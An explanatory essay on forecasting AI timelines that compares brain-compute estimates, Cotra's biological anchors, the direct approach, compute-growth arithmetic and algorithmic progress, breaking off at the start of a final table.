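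A computer as fast as a brain could run a human-level program if someone supplied one, but might take thousands of years to train it. In 2020, ten of Nvidia's V100 chips, at about $10,000 each, could reach 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Carlsmith warned that this did not mean human-level AI was close.

Moravec understandably left training out. Yudkowsky points out that a programmer in 1988 would write a chess program, perhaps adjust a few values, and run it. Researchers could then train neural networks only a few layers deep, and hardly anyone expected training to become the main expense.

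### Matching the compute of learning

Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, moved the comparison from running to training in a 2020 draft report on "biological anchors". She asked when a project could afford to train a transformative model, meaning one whose copies together would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. (That is a definition by impact, so it need not coincide with human-level AI.) If the human brain is the product of some kind of training, the compute used in that training might be enough for a machine. But it is unclear what should count as the brain's training, so Cotra used six different answers. Epoch AI summarised them in 2022:

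| Anchor | What it assumes about training | Median compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much compute as a brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within 17 minutes | 10³² |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, with feedback after years | 10³³ |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ |
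| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ |
| Evolution | As much compute as all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ |

All of these figures assume the algorithms of 2020.

The lifetime anchor treats a child's upbringing as one training run. Thirty-two years is about a billion seconds, so a brain running at Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. Epoch AI starts this anchor at 10²⁷ FLOP, presumably to allow for machines learning less efficiently than brains. Cotra still considered this too low, because engineers rarely match nature's efficiency at a first attempt and because the figure implied a substantial chance that AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the computer game StarCraft, had already used enough compute to be transformative.

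The evolution anchor treats natural selection as an enormous and wasteful search. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ of our ancestors and their relatives were alive at any time, and that the average one computed no faster than a tiny worm. Fossils can't confirm either number. A total of 10⁴¹ FLOP over 500 million years works out to several thousand FLOP/s per animal.

The neural-network anchors assume that a model needs to compute about as fast as a brain, and then use machine-learning results to estimate how many training examples it needs. Yudkowsky quotes Cotra's central figures as 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and 10¹³ examples. If each example lasts one second, training takes 10²⁹ FLOP. But the duration of an example depends on what the model is learning. Someone answering a quiz finds out at once whether the answer was right, but someone running a company may wait years to find out whether a decision was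 good. Cotra called this delay the effective horizon length, roughly the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. A ten-day horizon raises the training total to almost 10³⁵ FLOP. Cotra named the horizon length as her largest source of uncertainty, and there is still no good way to measure it for the work a human-level system would have to do.

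Cotra gave 65% of the weight to the three neural-network anchors, including 30% to the medium-horizon anchor. She gave the genome and evolution anchors 10% each and the lifetime anchor 5%. She kept the last 10% for the possibility that every anchor was far too low.

To turn the thresholds into dates, Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years, levelling off after a millionfold fall. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025 until it reached 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy, about $300 billion today. Better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years. The resulting median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. The estimated probability was 8% before 2030 and 78% before 2100.

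By 2022 she had moved her median to 2040, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander's 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten. He thinks her original date was about twenty years too late, mainly because of her estimate of algorithmic progress, which a later section covers. The choice of anchors mattered less. Keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the model's output because that anchor was near the middle of her range. This is reassuring about the averaging, but it doesn't show that the middle of the range is right. The lifetime and evolution anchors give thresholds 13 orders of magnitude apart, a gap that would take 54 years to cross even if computing power doubled every 15 months.

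### Whether biology limits the date at all

Yudkowsky, an AI risk researcher, rejects all of these numbers. He thinks the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power is needed at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot only the first of these on a graph, and even a careful estimate of the brain's computation doesn't supply the other two.

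Yudkowsky's best-known argument is an analogy with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects human-level AI to arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy in completely different ways. He argues that they use computation just as differently. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do many things in parallel that a chip might do more efficiently in sequence. Neurons are also noisy, which makes exact arithmetic very inefficient for them.

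The comparison with energy is a good warning, but it proves less than Yudkowsky claims. More electricity helps a model only by powering more computation, whereas increasing computation and data together has predictably lowered the loss of language models over many orders of magnitude of compute. Compute is at least a sensible quantity to set a threshold for, although the brain may be a poor basis for choosing that threshold.

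*Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (Karnofsky, 2021) defends Cotra's method on different grounds. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with her at Open Philanthropy, says the method gives a soft upper limit on the date rather than a precise estimate. He argues that once a project can afford to train a brain-sized network by brute force, somebody will probably build transformative AI that way or by some cheaper route, and better ideas can only bring the date forward. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, an earlier post on his blog Cold Takes, he had already agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard of the method.

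The limit holds only if the brute-force route works, and Yudkowsky and Karnofsky mainly disagree about whether it would. Yudkowsky thought it probably would not. He guessed that a GPT-style model scaled to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. Karnofsky thought something fairly close to the GPT design would probably work, given enough compute and some decades of further invention.

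The evidence since then favours Karnofsky. Astral Codex Ten reports that the scaling laws have mostly held and that no new approach has displaced deep learning. The test is imperfect because the models of the past two years also train on tasks with checkable answers and reason at length before replying, unlike the model Yudkowsky imagined. But Yudkowsky thought Cotra's median date was too late, and most forecasters now agree.

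Karnofsky's defence, which treats the estimate as an upper limit, also requires giving up the report's central date, the part that most people remember. Transformative AI in 2028 is compatible with an upper limit of 2050 but very unlikely if 2050 is the median. In passages that Karnofsky quotes, Cotra calls her result a rough central estimate. She considers it likely to be too early in the short run, when data or regulation might cause delays, and too late in the long run, when someone might have found another path.

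Yudkowsky concedes one possible use for the anchors. The compute needed to build human-level AI might range from that of evolution's whole search, for someone who knew nothing about minds, to little more than that of one brain, for someone who knew a great deal. Progress in AI lowers the requirement within this range, and he estimates that gradient descent, the method of small corrections used in training, has already lowered it by ten orders of magnitude. This explains the enormous range in Cotra's table, but it can't be used to make a forecast without knowing how fast the requirement is falling.

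### Extending the scaling laws

A third method uses measurements of AI systems instead of estimates about brains, so Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) call it the direct approach. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, they ask how much compute a model needs before a trained expert can't distinguish its output from a person's over a long stretch of work. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, gives the example of a software project. If nobody can tell whether an expert programmer or an AI wrote it, the AI can program.

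In the Chinchilla formula, even a perfect model would have a loss of E, and any loss above that is avoidable. This avoidable loss equals the average evidence each token gives an ideal judge trying to tell human text from the model's. Chinchilla's avoidable loss was 0.16, so after about 15 tokens the evidence adds up to 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10, and the judge can give odds of ten to one. To fool the judge for 1,000 times as many tokens, a model needs an avoidable loss 1,000 times smaller.

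Real people are much worse than an ideal judge, so Barnett and Besiroglu's method includes a model of how well humans can tell texts apart. The importance of this step is easy to see with the corrected Chinchilla constants. Suppose a model has to remain undetected for the whole of a 10,000-word scientific paper, or about 13,000 tokens:

| Judge | Training compute (FLOP) | Training data (trillions of tokens) |
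|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 2 × 10⁴⁰ | 260 million |
| Needs 10 times as much text as an ideal judge | 5 × 10³⁴ | 410,000 |
| Needs 100 times as much | 1 × 10²⁹ | 630 |

Each tenfold change in the judge's skill moves the threshold by more than five orders of magnitude. The highest threshold is about the same as Cotra's evolution anchor, and the lowest is only about 40 times the compute of the largest runs of 2026. Experiments on how well experts detect machine-written papers could narrow this range, but the judges would need to actively try to improve, since people learn a model's habits after reading enough of its work. The data requirements are also a problem, because the middle row requires more than 100 times the text on the whole web.

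Uncertainty in the constant E is a bigger problem. The avoidable loss in the last row of the table is only 0.018, so even a small error in E could exceed it. Correcting the Chinchilla fit moved E from 1.69 to 1.82, a change about seven times as large as that loss. E also may not measure how unpredictable human writing is. It is the loss that one kind of network, trained in one way on one collection of text, would approach with unlimited size and data, and a different network might achieve a lower loss.

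Matching human text is also a much harder task than matching human ability. Language models already predict the next word better than people do, and a chess program can beat every human while playing in an obviously inhuman style. In *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* (2023), Barnett accepts this and presents the result as an upper bound on how hard it is to train a model that can think reliably over long sequences. As with Karnofsky's defence, the bound holds only if the method works at the required scale. In the same paper, Barnett calls the whole framework very speculative.

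*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that the online version, with its standard settings, gives a median of 2036 for transformative AI and a 70% chance by 2050. This median is well before Cotra's, but the threshold explains only part of the difference, because the newer model also uses more recent data on spending and algorithms. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* carries a warning that the output is an extrapolation of trends and not its authors' considered opinion about the date.

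### How little text a person needs

People learn language from far less text than models do. Someone who hears and reads 20,000 words a day would take in 146 million words, or about 195 million tokens, by the age of 20. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which is 77,000 times as many. Even a person who read at a normal speed of three or four words a second, for 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 32, would read only about 3 billion tokens.

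Human-level ability doesn't inherently require trillions of words, since humans reach it with far fewer. The requirement in the Chinchilla formula comes from current training methods, and a better method could reduce it, so a shortage of text need not be a permanent barrier. But we can't infer from this when anyone will find such a method, or that today's methods will fail if they get enough data.

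The comparison is also not quite fair, because children see, touch and move as well as listen. At the previous section's rate of 30 tokens per second of video, twenty years of waking life would add about 13 billion tokens, which narrows the gap with Llama 3 to a factor of about 1,200. A finer encoding of the video would narrow it further, so the exact ratio means little. Still, people born blind learn to reason as well as anyone else, which suggests that the quantity of visual data isn't the main explanation.

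Evolution may explain more, because a newborn's brain already has a structure that natural selection shaped over hundreds of millions of years. The genome holds less than a billion bytes, so it cannot contain much knowledge of the world, but it could contain a very good method of learning. Models also have to learn much more than any individual does. A person who knows tax law in one language is useful, while a chatbot has to know some law, medicine, chemistry and programming in dozens of languages. A better comparison would use the amount of text a model needs to match one person at that person's job, which the totals above don't show.

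Brains also seem to use far more computation per token than language models do. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain performs about 6 × 10²³ FLOP in twenty years, or 3 × 10¹⁵ for every token it hears or reads. Llama 3.1 405B used about 2.4 × 10¹² per token in training, less than a thousandth as much. A lot of the brain's computation goes into seeing and moving, so the difference for language alone is smaller. But people may partly make up for having little data by thinking about it more.

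If models could use more compute to learn more from the same text, cheaper chips would directly relieve the shortage of text. Chai and Xiong's experiments with repeated text showed that current training methods allow this only to a limited extent. A forecaster therefore can't treat compute and data as interchangeable, and a system trained with as much compute as a human brain uses while growing up may still lack whatever allows a child to learn from so few words.

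### Thresholds that AI has already passed

Computers have passed several of the proposed thresholds, which makes it possible to test them:

| Threshold | Size | Passed by |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed | 10¹³ calculations a second | Supercomputers, by 2008 |
| Carlsmith's best guess | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | A single H100 chip, at its peak speed |
| Dettmers's estimate | 10²¹ FLOP/s | The Colossus 2 data centre, 2026 |
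| Twenty years of a brain at Carlsmith's best guess | 6 × 10²³ FLOP | Chinchilla (almost exactly equal), 2022 |
| Cotra's lifetime anchor | 10²⁸ FLOP with 2020 algorithms | Probably the largest runs of 2026 |

Cotra's figure assumes 2020 algorithms, so a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP exceeds it if algorithms have become at least 3.3 times as efficient since then. Even her cautious assumption about algorithmic progress implies at least that much improvement.

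The clearest case is Chinchilla, which used the same compute as a person's first twenty years and was trained on about 7,000 times as many words, but was nowhere near able to do most human jobs. Opinion is more divided on the larger models that followed. The researchers surveyed in December 2024 still placed high-level machine intelligence well in the future, but about a fifth of those in the small October 2026 poll thought AGI already existed.

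Defenders of the thresholds have reasonable answers. Carlsmith said only that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was probably enough with the right software. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of 5% because she expected it to be too low, so passing it without result is only weak evidence against her model. Karnofsky calls Moravec's forecast impressive for its time, since most people in 1988 thought such machines were far off. That praise seems generous, because Karnofsky's own median when he wrote it was about 2060, which means he expected Moravec to be wrong by at least forty years.

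The results show that hardware as fast as a brain isn't sufficient for human-level AI, and neither is a human lifetime's worth of compute with the training methods of 2022. They provide little evidence about the higher thresholds, which is a weakness in the method. Each time AI passes an anchor and nothing transformative happens, the forecaster can shift probability to the next one up. The highest anchor is 10⁴¹ FLOP, so probably nobody now alive will see AI pass them all.

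The short-horizon anchor, at 10³² FLOP, is the next real test. Astral Codex Ten is premature in considering it refuted on the grounds that AI can do most tasks that take a person seconds, and some that take hours, without being AGI. The horizon in Cotra's model is the time it takes to tell whether a change to an AI model has helped, which need not match the length of the tasks the AI can do. No system has been trained with that much compute, either. If algorithms have become three times as efficient each year, the rate Astral Codex Ten uses, a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to about 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP with 2020 methods, or a fiftieth of the threshold.

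## Calculating a date and testing its assumptions

Once a forecaster has chosen a threshold, the date takes one line of arithmetic:

years needed = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ largest training run so far)

The logarithm is the number of times training compute has to double. In RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), forecasters estimate whether anyone will train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027. When the question opened, the largest known run was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so compute has to double once. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. If no company spends more on a run than xAI did, a 15-month doubling time gives October 2026, one of 1.74 years (growth of 49% a year) gives spring 2027, and one of 2.46 years gives the end of 2027, after the deadline. But training compute has been growing fivefold a year,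 and at that rate it doubles in five months. Epoch AI still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, though companies have very probably exceeded it without publishing a figure.

The same starting point gives these waits for larger thresholds, in years from mid-2025:

| Threshold (FLOP) | Doublings | 15-month doubling | 1.74-year doubling | 2.46-year doubling | Compute grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
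| 10²⁹ | 7.6 | 9.6 | 13.3 | 18.8 | 3.3 |
| 10³¹ | 14.3 | 17.9 | 24.9 | 35.2 | 6.2 |
| 10³³ | 20.9 | 26.2 | 36.4 | 51.5 | 9.0 |

The three columns with doubling times keep spending and the length of training runs at their 2025 levels, so training compute grows only as chips get cheaper. None of the figures allow for better algorithms. The lowest threshold is about the compute needed to train a brain-sized network if each training example lasted one second, and the highest is Cotra's genome anchor.

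A 15-month doubling time gives a date of early 2035 for 10²⁹ FLOP and 2051 for 10³³ FLOP. A 2.46-year doubling time gives 2044 and 2077. The gap grows from 9 years to 25 because an error in the doubling time adds up over more doublings. Growth of fivefold a year reaches even the highest threshold in 2034, before a 15-month doubling time reaches the lowest.

The fixed-spending dates also move earlier when someone repeats the calculation every year from the newest record, as long as spending is rising. Fivefold growth removes 2.3 doublings from the total each year. At 15 months each, those doublings would have taken 2.9 years, so after one year the forecast date is almost two years earlier. With a doubling time of 2.46 years, it is almost five years earlier. This drift comes from wrongly assuming that spending stays fixed, so it is not evidence that AI has sped up.

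### Which assumptions move the date most

A base case lets forecasters change one assumption at a time. The one used here assumes a threshold of 10³¹ FLOP and training compute that grows fivefold a year until mid-2030, then only 49% a year as chips get cheaper. The largest training run reaches 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP by mid-2030. The remaining 6.4-fold increase takes another 4.7 years, so the largest run reaches the threshold in early 2035.

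| Assumption | Favourable value | Date | Unfavourable value | Date | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁹ FLOP | 2028 | 10³³ FLOP | 2046 | 18 years |
| End of growth in spending | mid-2032 | 2031 | mid-2028 | 2041 | 10 years |
| Doubling time of price-performance | 15 months | 2032 | 2.46 years | 2039 | 7 years |
| Training data | no shortage | 2035 | grows 10% a year beyond 300 trillion tokens | 2059 | 24 years |

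The threshold should rank first, even though the data row shows a larger difference. Four orders of magnitude is a modest range for the threshold, since Cotra's anchors span thirteen, and a threshold of 10⁴¹ FLOP would move the date to 2092. If spending never rises, a difference of four orders of magnitude shifts the date by 17 years with a 15-month doubling time and by 33 years with a 2.46-year doubling time. If fivefold annual growth never stops, it still shifts the date by almost six years.

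Growth in spending comes second because nobody knows how long it will last. The past growth rate of training compute is fairly well measured, with Epoch AI giving a 90% range of four- to sixfold a year. Sustaining the highest rate in that range instead of the lowest would shorten the wait for 10³³ FLOP only from 10.5 years to 8.1. An error in the starting point matters even less. If Grok 4 used half as much compute as Epoch AI estimates, fivefold yearly growth would make up the difference in five months.

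The doubling time of price-performance, which usually gets the most attention, has the third-largest effect on the forecast date. A faster rate lets the same spending buy more compute both before and after 2030, but varying the doubling time moves the date by seven years, much less than the eighteen years from varying the threshold.

Data is hard to rank because a shortage might cause no delay or a very long one. A run of 10³¹ FLOP needs about 5,800 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter, which is 19 times the estimated 300 trillion available. If practice tasks, images and model-written text can make up the difference, the date doesn't change. If developers have to wait for the web to grow, at 10% a year, usable compute grows by only 21% a year from 2028 and the date moves to 2059. Villalobos and colleagues thought developers would probably overcome the shortage, so 2059 is closer to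 a worst case than to a date with even odds.

The order also depends on the threshold. If 10²⁹ FLOP is enough, assuming that spending stops growing in 2028 rather than 2032 changes the date by less than a year, because the largest runs are nearly at the threshold by 2028. If the threshold is 10³³ FLOP, the date changes by twelve years.

Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, tested Cotra's model in a similar way, using predictions from a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The tournament included 80 superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, and 31 or 32 of them answered each relevant question. Their predictions implied that the price of computing would halve every 4.1 years and that spending on the largest run would double every 8.4 years. Hadshar gives Cotra's figure as 2.5 years for both. Affordable compute would grow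 tenfold in 4.2 years at Cotra's rates and in 9.2 years at the superforecasters' rates.

With the superforecasters' numbers, the model's median moved from about 2050 to about 2090. Their most aggressive estimates gave 2065, and their most conservative gave some time after 2100. Slower growth in spending contributed most to the change, followed by slower progress in chip prices. Hadshar kept Cotra's thresholds throughout and warns that the output is very sensitive to them. With low enough thresholds, even the superforecasters' pessimistic inputs are compatible with human-level AI arriving very soon.

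### A probability for each threshold

A forecaster who doesn't know the threshold can assign a probability to each possible value instead of picking one. Rohin Shah's summary of Cotra's report in the Alignment Newsletter explains how to get from these probabilities to a date. For each year, the model estimates how much compute the richest project could afford. The chance that transformative AI is affordable by that year is the total probability of all thresholds at or below that amount.

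Cotra's weights can serve as an example. Each weight is the probability that a given route is the cheapest one that works. The following table treats each anchor as a single number, its median, and uses the growth rates of the base case above:

| Threshold (FLOP) | Weight | Year reached | Chance by that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁸ | 5% | 2027 | 5% |
| 10³² | 20% | 2040 | 25% |
| 10³³ | 10% | 2046 | 35% |
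| 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2055 | 65% |
| 10³⁷ | 15% | 2069 | 80% |
| 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2092 | 90% |
| Higher still | 10% | no date | – |

The chance passes 50% in 2055, which is therefore the median date. This is close to Cotra's 2052 only by coincidence, because she assumed slower growth in compute and added algorithmic progress, which the table leaves out. Her anchors are also wide distributions rather than single numbers, so her curve rises smoothly instead of in steps.

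A median of 2055 means that, on these assumptions, the threshold is as likely as not to become affordable by then. There is a 25% chance that this happens by 2040 and a 20% chance that it happens after 2069 or never. The mean date is undefined because there is a 10% chance that it never happens. The median also depends heavily on judgement about the weights. Moving the 30% weight from 3 × 10³⁴ to 10³² FLOP raises the chance by 2040 to 55% and brings the median forward by fifteen years, without any change in chip prices.

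The table still understates the uncertainty because it uses one growth rate for every threshold. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* makes this objection to her model. She uses a range of thresholds, from about 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP, but only single estimates for chip prices, algorithms and spending, so her final distribution omits the uncertainty in those estimates. In the example above, the median moves to 2046 if price-performance doubles every 15 months and to 2067 if it doubles every 2.46 years. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, also thought that fixed values made the model overconfident, according to Astral Codex Ten.

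One commenter expected chip prices to fall more slowly than Cotra predicted, and concluded that the dates should be both later and more uncertain. A reader replied that extra uncertainty by itself raises the chance of a very early date as well as a very late one. The reader was right, and people often forget this when they cite a model's weaknesses as a reason to expect AI later.

### Common errors

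The fivefold yearly growth in training compute counts the operations that developers performed, so it already includes gains from cheaper chips. Multiplying it by 1.49 for the yearly improvement in price-performance counts those gains twice. It gives 7.5-fold growth, which reaches 10³³ FLOP in 7.2 years instead of 9.0. Price-performance should instead multiply the 3.5-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI finds in training costs, which gives close to fivefold growth in compute. If the separate factors multiply to much more than the measured total, the forecast counts some gain twice. Lower-precision arithmetic is a likely candidate. Hadshar notes that Cotra's forecast of computing prices already allowed for it, so it should not be added separately.

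Confusing FLOP with FLOP/s produces much larger errors. Epoch AI points out that Cotra's prices are in FLOP per dollar, the total computation a dollar buys, while most studies of GPUs measure FLOP/s per dollar. For example, an H100 with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s cost about $30,000 in 2023, or 3.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar. If it runs for four years at 40% of its peak, each dollar buys about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Cotra's 2022 forecast for 2025 was 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, about twice as much.

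An answer that is wrong by a factor of several million usually means that someone left out the training time in seconds when converting between FLOP/s and FLOP. A training run of three and a half months lasts 9.2 million seconds, so omitting this factor causes an error of 23 doublings, or 29 years at 15 months per doubling. People make the same mistake when they compare the brain's estimated 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP and conclude that AI passed the human level long ago.

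A forecaster can check whether projected spending exceeds any sensible ceiling by calculating the cost of a training run in the final year. At 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, a run the size of Grok 4's uses up about $300 million worth of chips. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it reaches 10³³ FLOP nine years later. Over the same period, costs that grow 3.5-fold a year rise 80,000-fold, to $24 trillion for one training run, or about four-fifths of what the United States produces in a year.

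Cotra avoided this with her limit of 1% of GDP. According to the Alignment Newsletter, she inferred from the Manhattan and Apollo projects that a government could spend about 0.75% of GDP for around four years. She raised this to 1% for five years because transformative AI would be worth more. She also assumed that a whole project costs five times as much as its final run, which leaves about $300 billion for that run. Costs that start at $300 million in mid-2025 reach this limit at the beginning of 2031, when the largest run is about 3.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. This is close to the base case, in which spending stops growing in mid-2030.

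A trend in chip prices can hide rising spending on chip factories. One reader of *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, who worked in the chip industry, pointed out that the cost of a leading factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes about 25. If both trends continued, a single factory would cost as much as the world's annual output by about 2080. The reader suggested that, if rising investment in factories drove the progress in chips, holding that investment to a constant share of the economy could lengthen a doubling time of 3.5 years to about twenty. Another reader answered that newer factories also produce much more, so the cost per chip has stayed fairly steady. That explains why chips have been affordable so far, but the industry still has to pay for each new factory.

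Another error is to treat a sufficient condition as a necessary one, as when a forecaster writes that human-level AI "cannot" arrive before 10³³ FLOP is affordable. The anchors are at best upper limits on the compute needed. Karnofsky writes on Cold Takes that transformative AI will probably not come from one enormous run of trial and error. He expects narrower systems to spread through the economy, attract money and data, and gradually take over more of the work. Shah adds in his summary that a system far better than people at some tasks and worse at others might be transformative, and cheaper to train than one with a human's balance of abilities.

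The opposite mistake is to assume that AI arrives as soon as the compute is affordable. Shah notes that data, training environments or human feedback could be lacking, and that regulation or a loss of interest could stall research. The superforecasters evidently had similar doubts. Their inputs to Cotra's model implied a 35% chance that the compute for transformative AI would be affordable by 2070, but when asked directly about transformative AI by that year, they gave a median of 3.75%. Some of the difference comes from the definition of transformative AI, which required the world economy to grow by more than 15% in a year. They gave 13% for AGI, which is still well below 35%.

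A forecast of a single year with no range may contain any of these errors without anyone noticing. Cotra reported that the medians she found plausible ranged from 2040 to 2080. This range covers only the median, and there is a considerable chance that AI arrives before 2040 or after 2080. Karnofsky was unusually careful to describe his uncertainty. He put the chance of transformative AI at at least 10% by 2036, at 50% by 2060 and at two-thirds by 2100. For each year, he also said how far someone else's estimate could differ before he would find it hard to understand. For 2060, he could sympathise with anything from 25% to 75%.

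## Checking the date against algorithms and measured capability

The dates calculated so far assume that a training run of a given size always produces the same ability. That assumption is false, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with less compute. Since 2024 they have also made models much better by training them to reason before they answer, sometimes without a larger training run. It is hard to say how far these improvements move the date, because their rate is much harder to measure than the price of a chip.

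### Measuring how fast methods improve

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how quickly the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls. If a model from 2024 matches one from 2022 with a ninth of the training compute, efficiency has grown threefold a year. The cleanest test would train old and new designs at many sizes, but that is expensive. Most estimates therefore rely on models that developers built for other reasons, which differ in size, data and design all at once.

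Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 with known results on the same collections of text. They adapted the Chinchilla formula so that each parameter and each token counts for more as methods improve:

L = A/(N × e^(aY))^α + B/(D × e^(bY))^β

Y is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b are the yearly rates of improvement. The equation leaves out E, the loss of a perfect model, because it could not be estimated from the data. Compute is proportional to N × D, so a + b is the growth rate of "effective compute", which is actual compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, so efficiency grew about 2.7-fold a year (95% interval 1.8 to 6.3).

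Predicting text is only a proxy for ability, and most tests of ability become useless for comparison within a few years because new models get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by linking 38 tests through the models that had taken several of them:

score = σ(s × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D now stands for the difficulty of the test, s is a slope for each test, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. Fitting 1,324 scores from 179 models puts all the models and tests on one scale, where GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

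The effect of better methods can be separated from that of more compute by assuming that C = k × ln(F) + b, where C is measured capability, F is training compute and b rises as methods improve. The value of k was estimated from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each generation differ in size but use the same training methods. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models, so efficiency grew by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. But this estimate of k uses only twelve models. The first two generations alone give a yearly factor of four to five, the third gives 20, and the full range is from 1 (no progress) to 50.

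The highest estimates come from a simpler method, which tracks how fast the compute used to reach a given level of ability falls. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites a 2025 estimate by Aaron Scher that it falls 20-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200. This method can produce absurd results because there are so few models at each level. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with perhaps a fifth of the compute, which would be a 240-million-fold gain if compounded over a year.

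This method also measures how little compute a developer needs to match an existing ability, which is easier than reaching it first. The later developer can train a small model on a larger one's output, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's ability with 3% of its training compute. Distillation very quickly reduces the compute needed to reproduce known abilities, but there is no human-level model to distil yet, so a forecast of the first one should use a lower rate of reduction.

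Even the moderate estimates depend on doubtful assumptions. The 2024 model assumes that all developers are equally good at any given time, and a critic, Parker Whitfill, argued that correcting for this could lower the growth rate by a factor of up to nine. The estimates may also be too low, because hardly any fully count gains from training after the main text-prediction stage, since companies keep that compute secret. The review's author, who worked on the 2024 paper, now guesses a tenfold gain per year across all kinds of training, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

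### Gains that depend on scale and on data

If efficiency grew tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. That is hard to reconcile with their fairly similar designs.

Part of the explanation may be that some methods help more in larger training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 estimate implies over about a decade. They first removed recent improvements from a small transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and found that most gave less than a twofold gain. They then trained transformers and LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, at a range of sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly poor loss, and 29 times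 less to reach a better one.

Extending those curves to the compute of 2023 gives the transformer a 352-fold advantage under the older, data-poor scaling rule. Switching to the Chinchilla rule multiplies that by 3.7, and all other changes multiply it by 2.6, for a total gain of about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule make up 88% of the gain. The extrapolation is very long, since the LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP and the target is 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Still, the experiments are direct evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, at least for small models.

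If most of the gain works this way, a forecaster can easily count it twice. Efficiency measured against an LSTM keeps growing by about 63% a year because developers train ever larger transformers, but the same models show a constant twofold gain over an ordinary transformer. A forecaster who takes a threshold from the scaling law for transformers, then lowers it every year by the historical rate of algorithmic progress, may be adding improvements that the scaling law already includes.

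Better data is the other likely explanation. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that carefully processed and model-written text accounts for most of what people call algorithmic progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the model designs and open datasets of 2019 with recent ones and found that the newer data helped more than the newer designs. They say it would be naive, though, to conclude that the work on models hardly mattered. Data also explains better than scale why models kept improving in 2025, when the training compute of the best ones grew little. A forecast that treats data and algorithmic progress as separate trends counts some of the same progress twice.

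### The price of a chip and the price of an ability

The cost of training a model to a given level of capability depends on the price of computing and how much computing that level requires. Suppose a model costs $100 million to train. If price-performance grows 49% a year and methods stay the same, an equally good model costs $67 million a year later. Chip prices measure this decline but not the further savings from better methods. If training efficiency also triples that year, the cost falls to $22 million, and if it grows sixfold, to $11 million.

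Whether better methods or better hardware contributed more depends on the scale of training. Gundlach and colleagues compare an estimated 22,000-fold gain from methods with the 32-fold hardware gain that Moore's law implies over ten years. But for models trained with about 10¹⁶ FLOP, they estimate that better methods may have contributed only 20-fold, less than hardware. A small laboratory has therefore gained about as much from cheaper chips as from better methods, while a large developer has gained far more from methods.

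The effect on the forecast date can be large. The following table adds algorithmic progress to the base case of the previous section, in which training compute grows fivefold a year until mid-2030 and 49% a year after that. The thresholds are the amounts that human-level AI would need with the methods of mid-2025:

| Yearly growth in efficiency | 10³¹ FLOP | 10³³ FLOP | 10³⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
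| None | 2035 | 2046 | 2069 |
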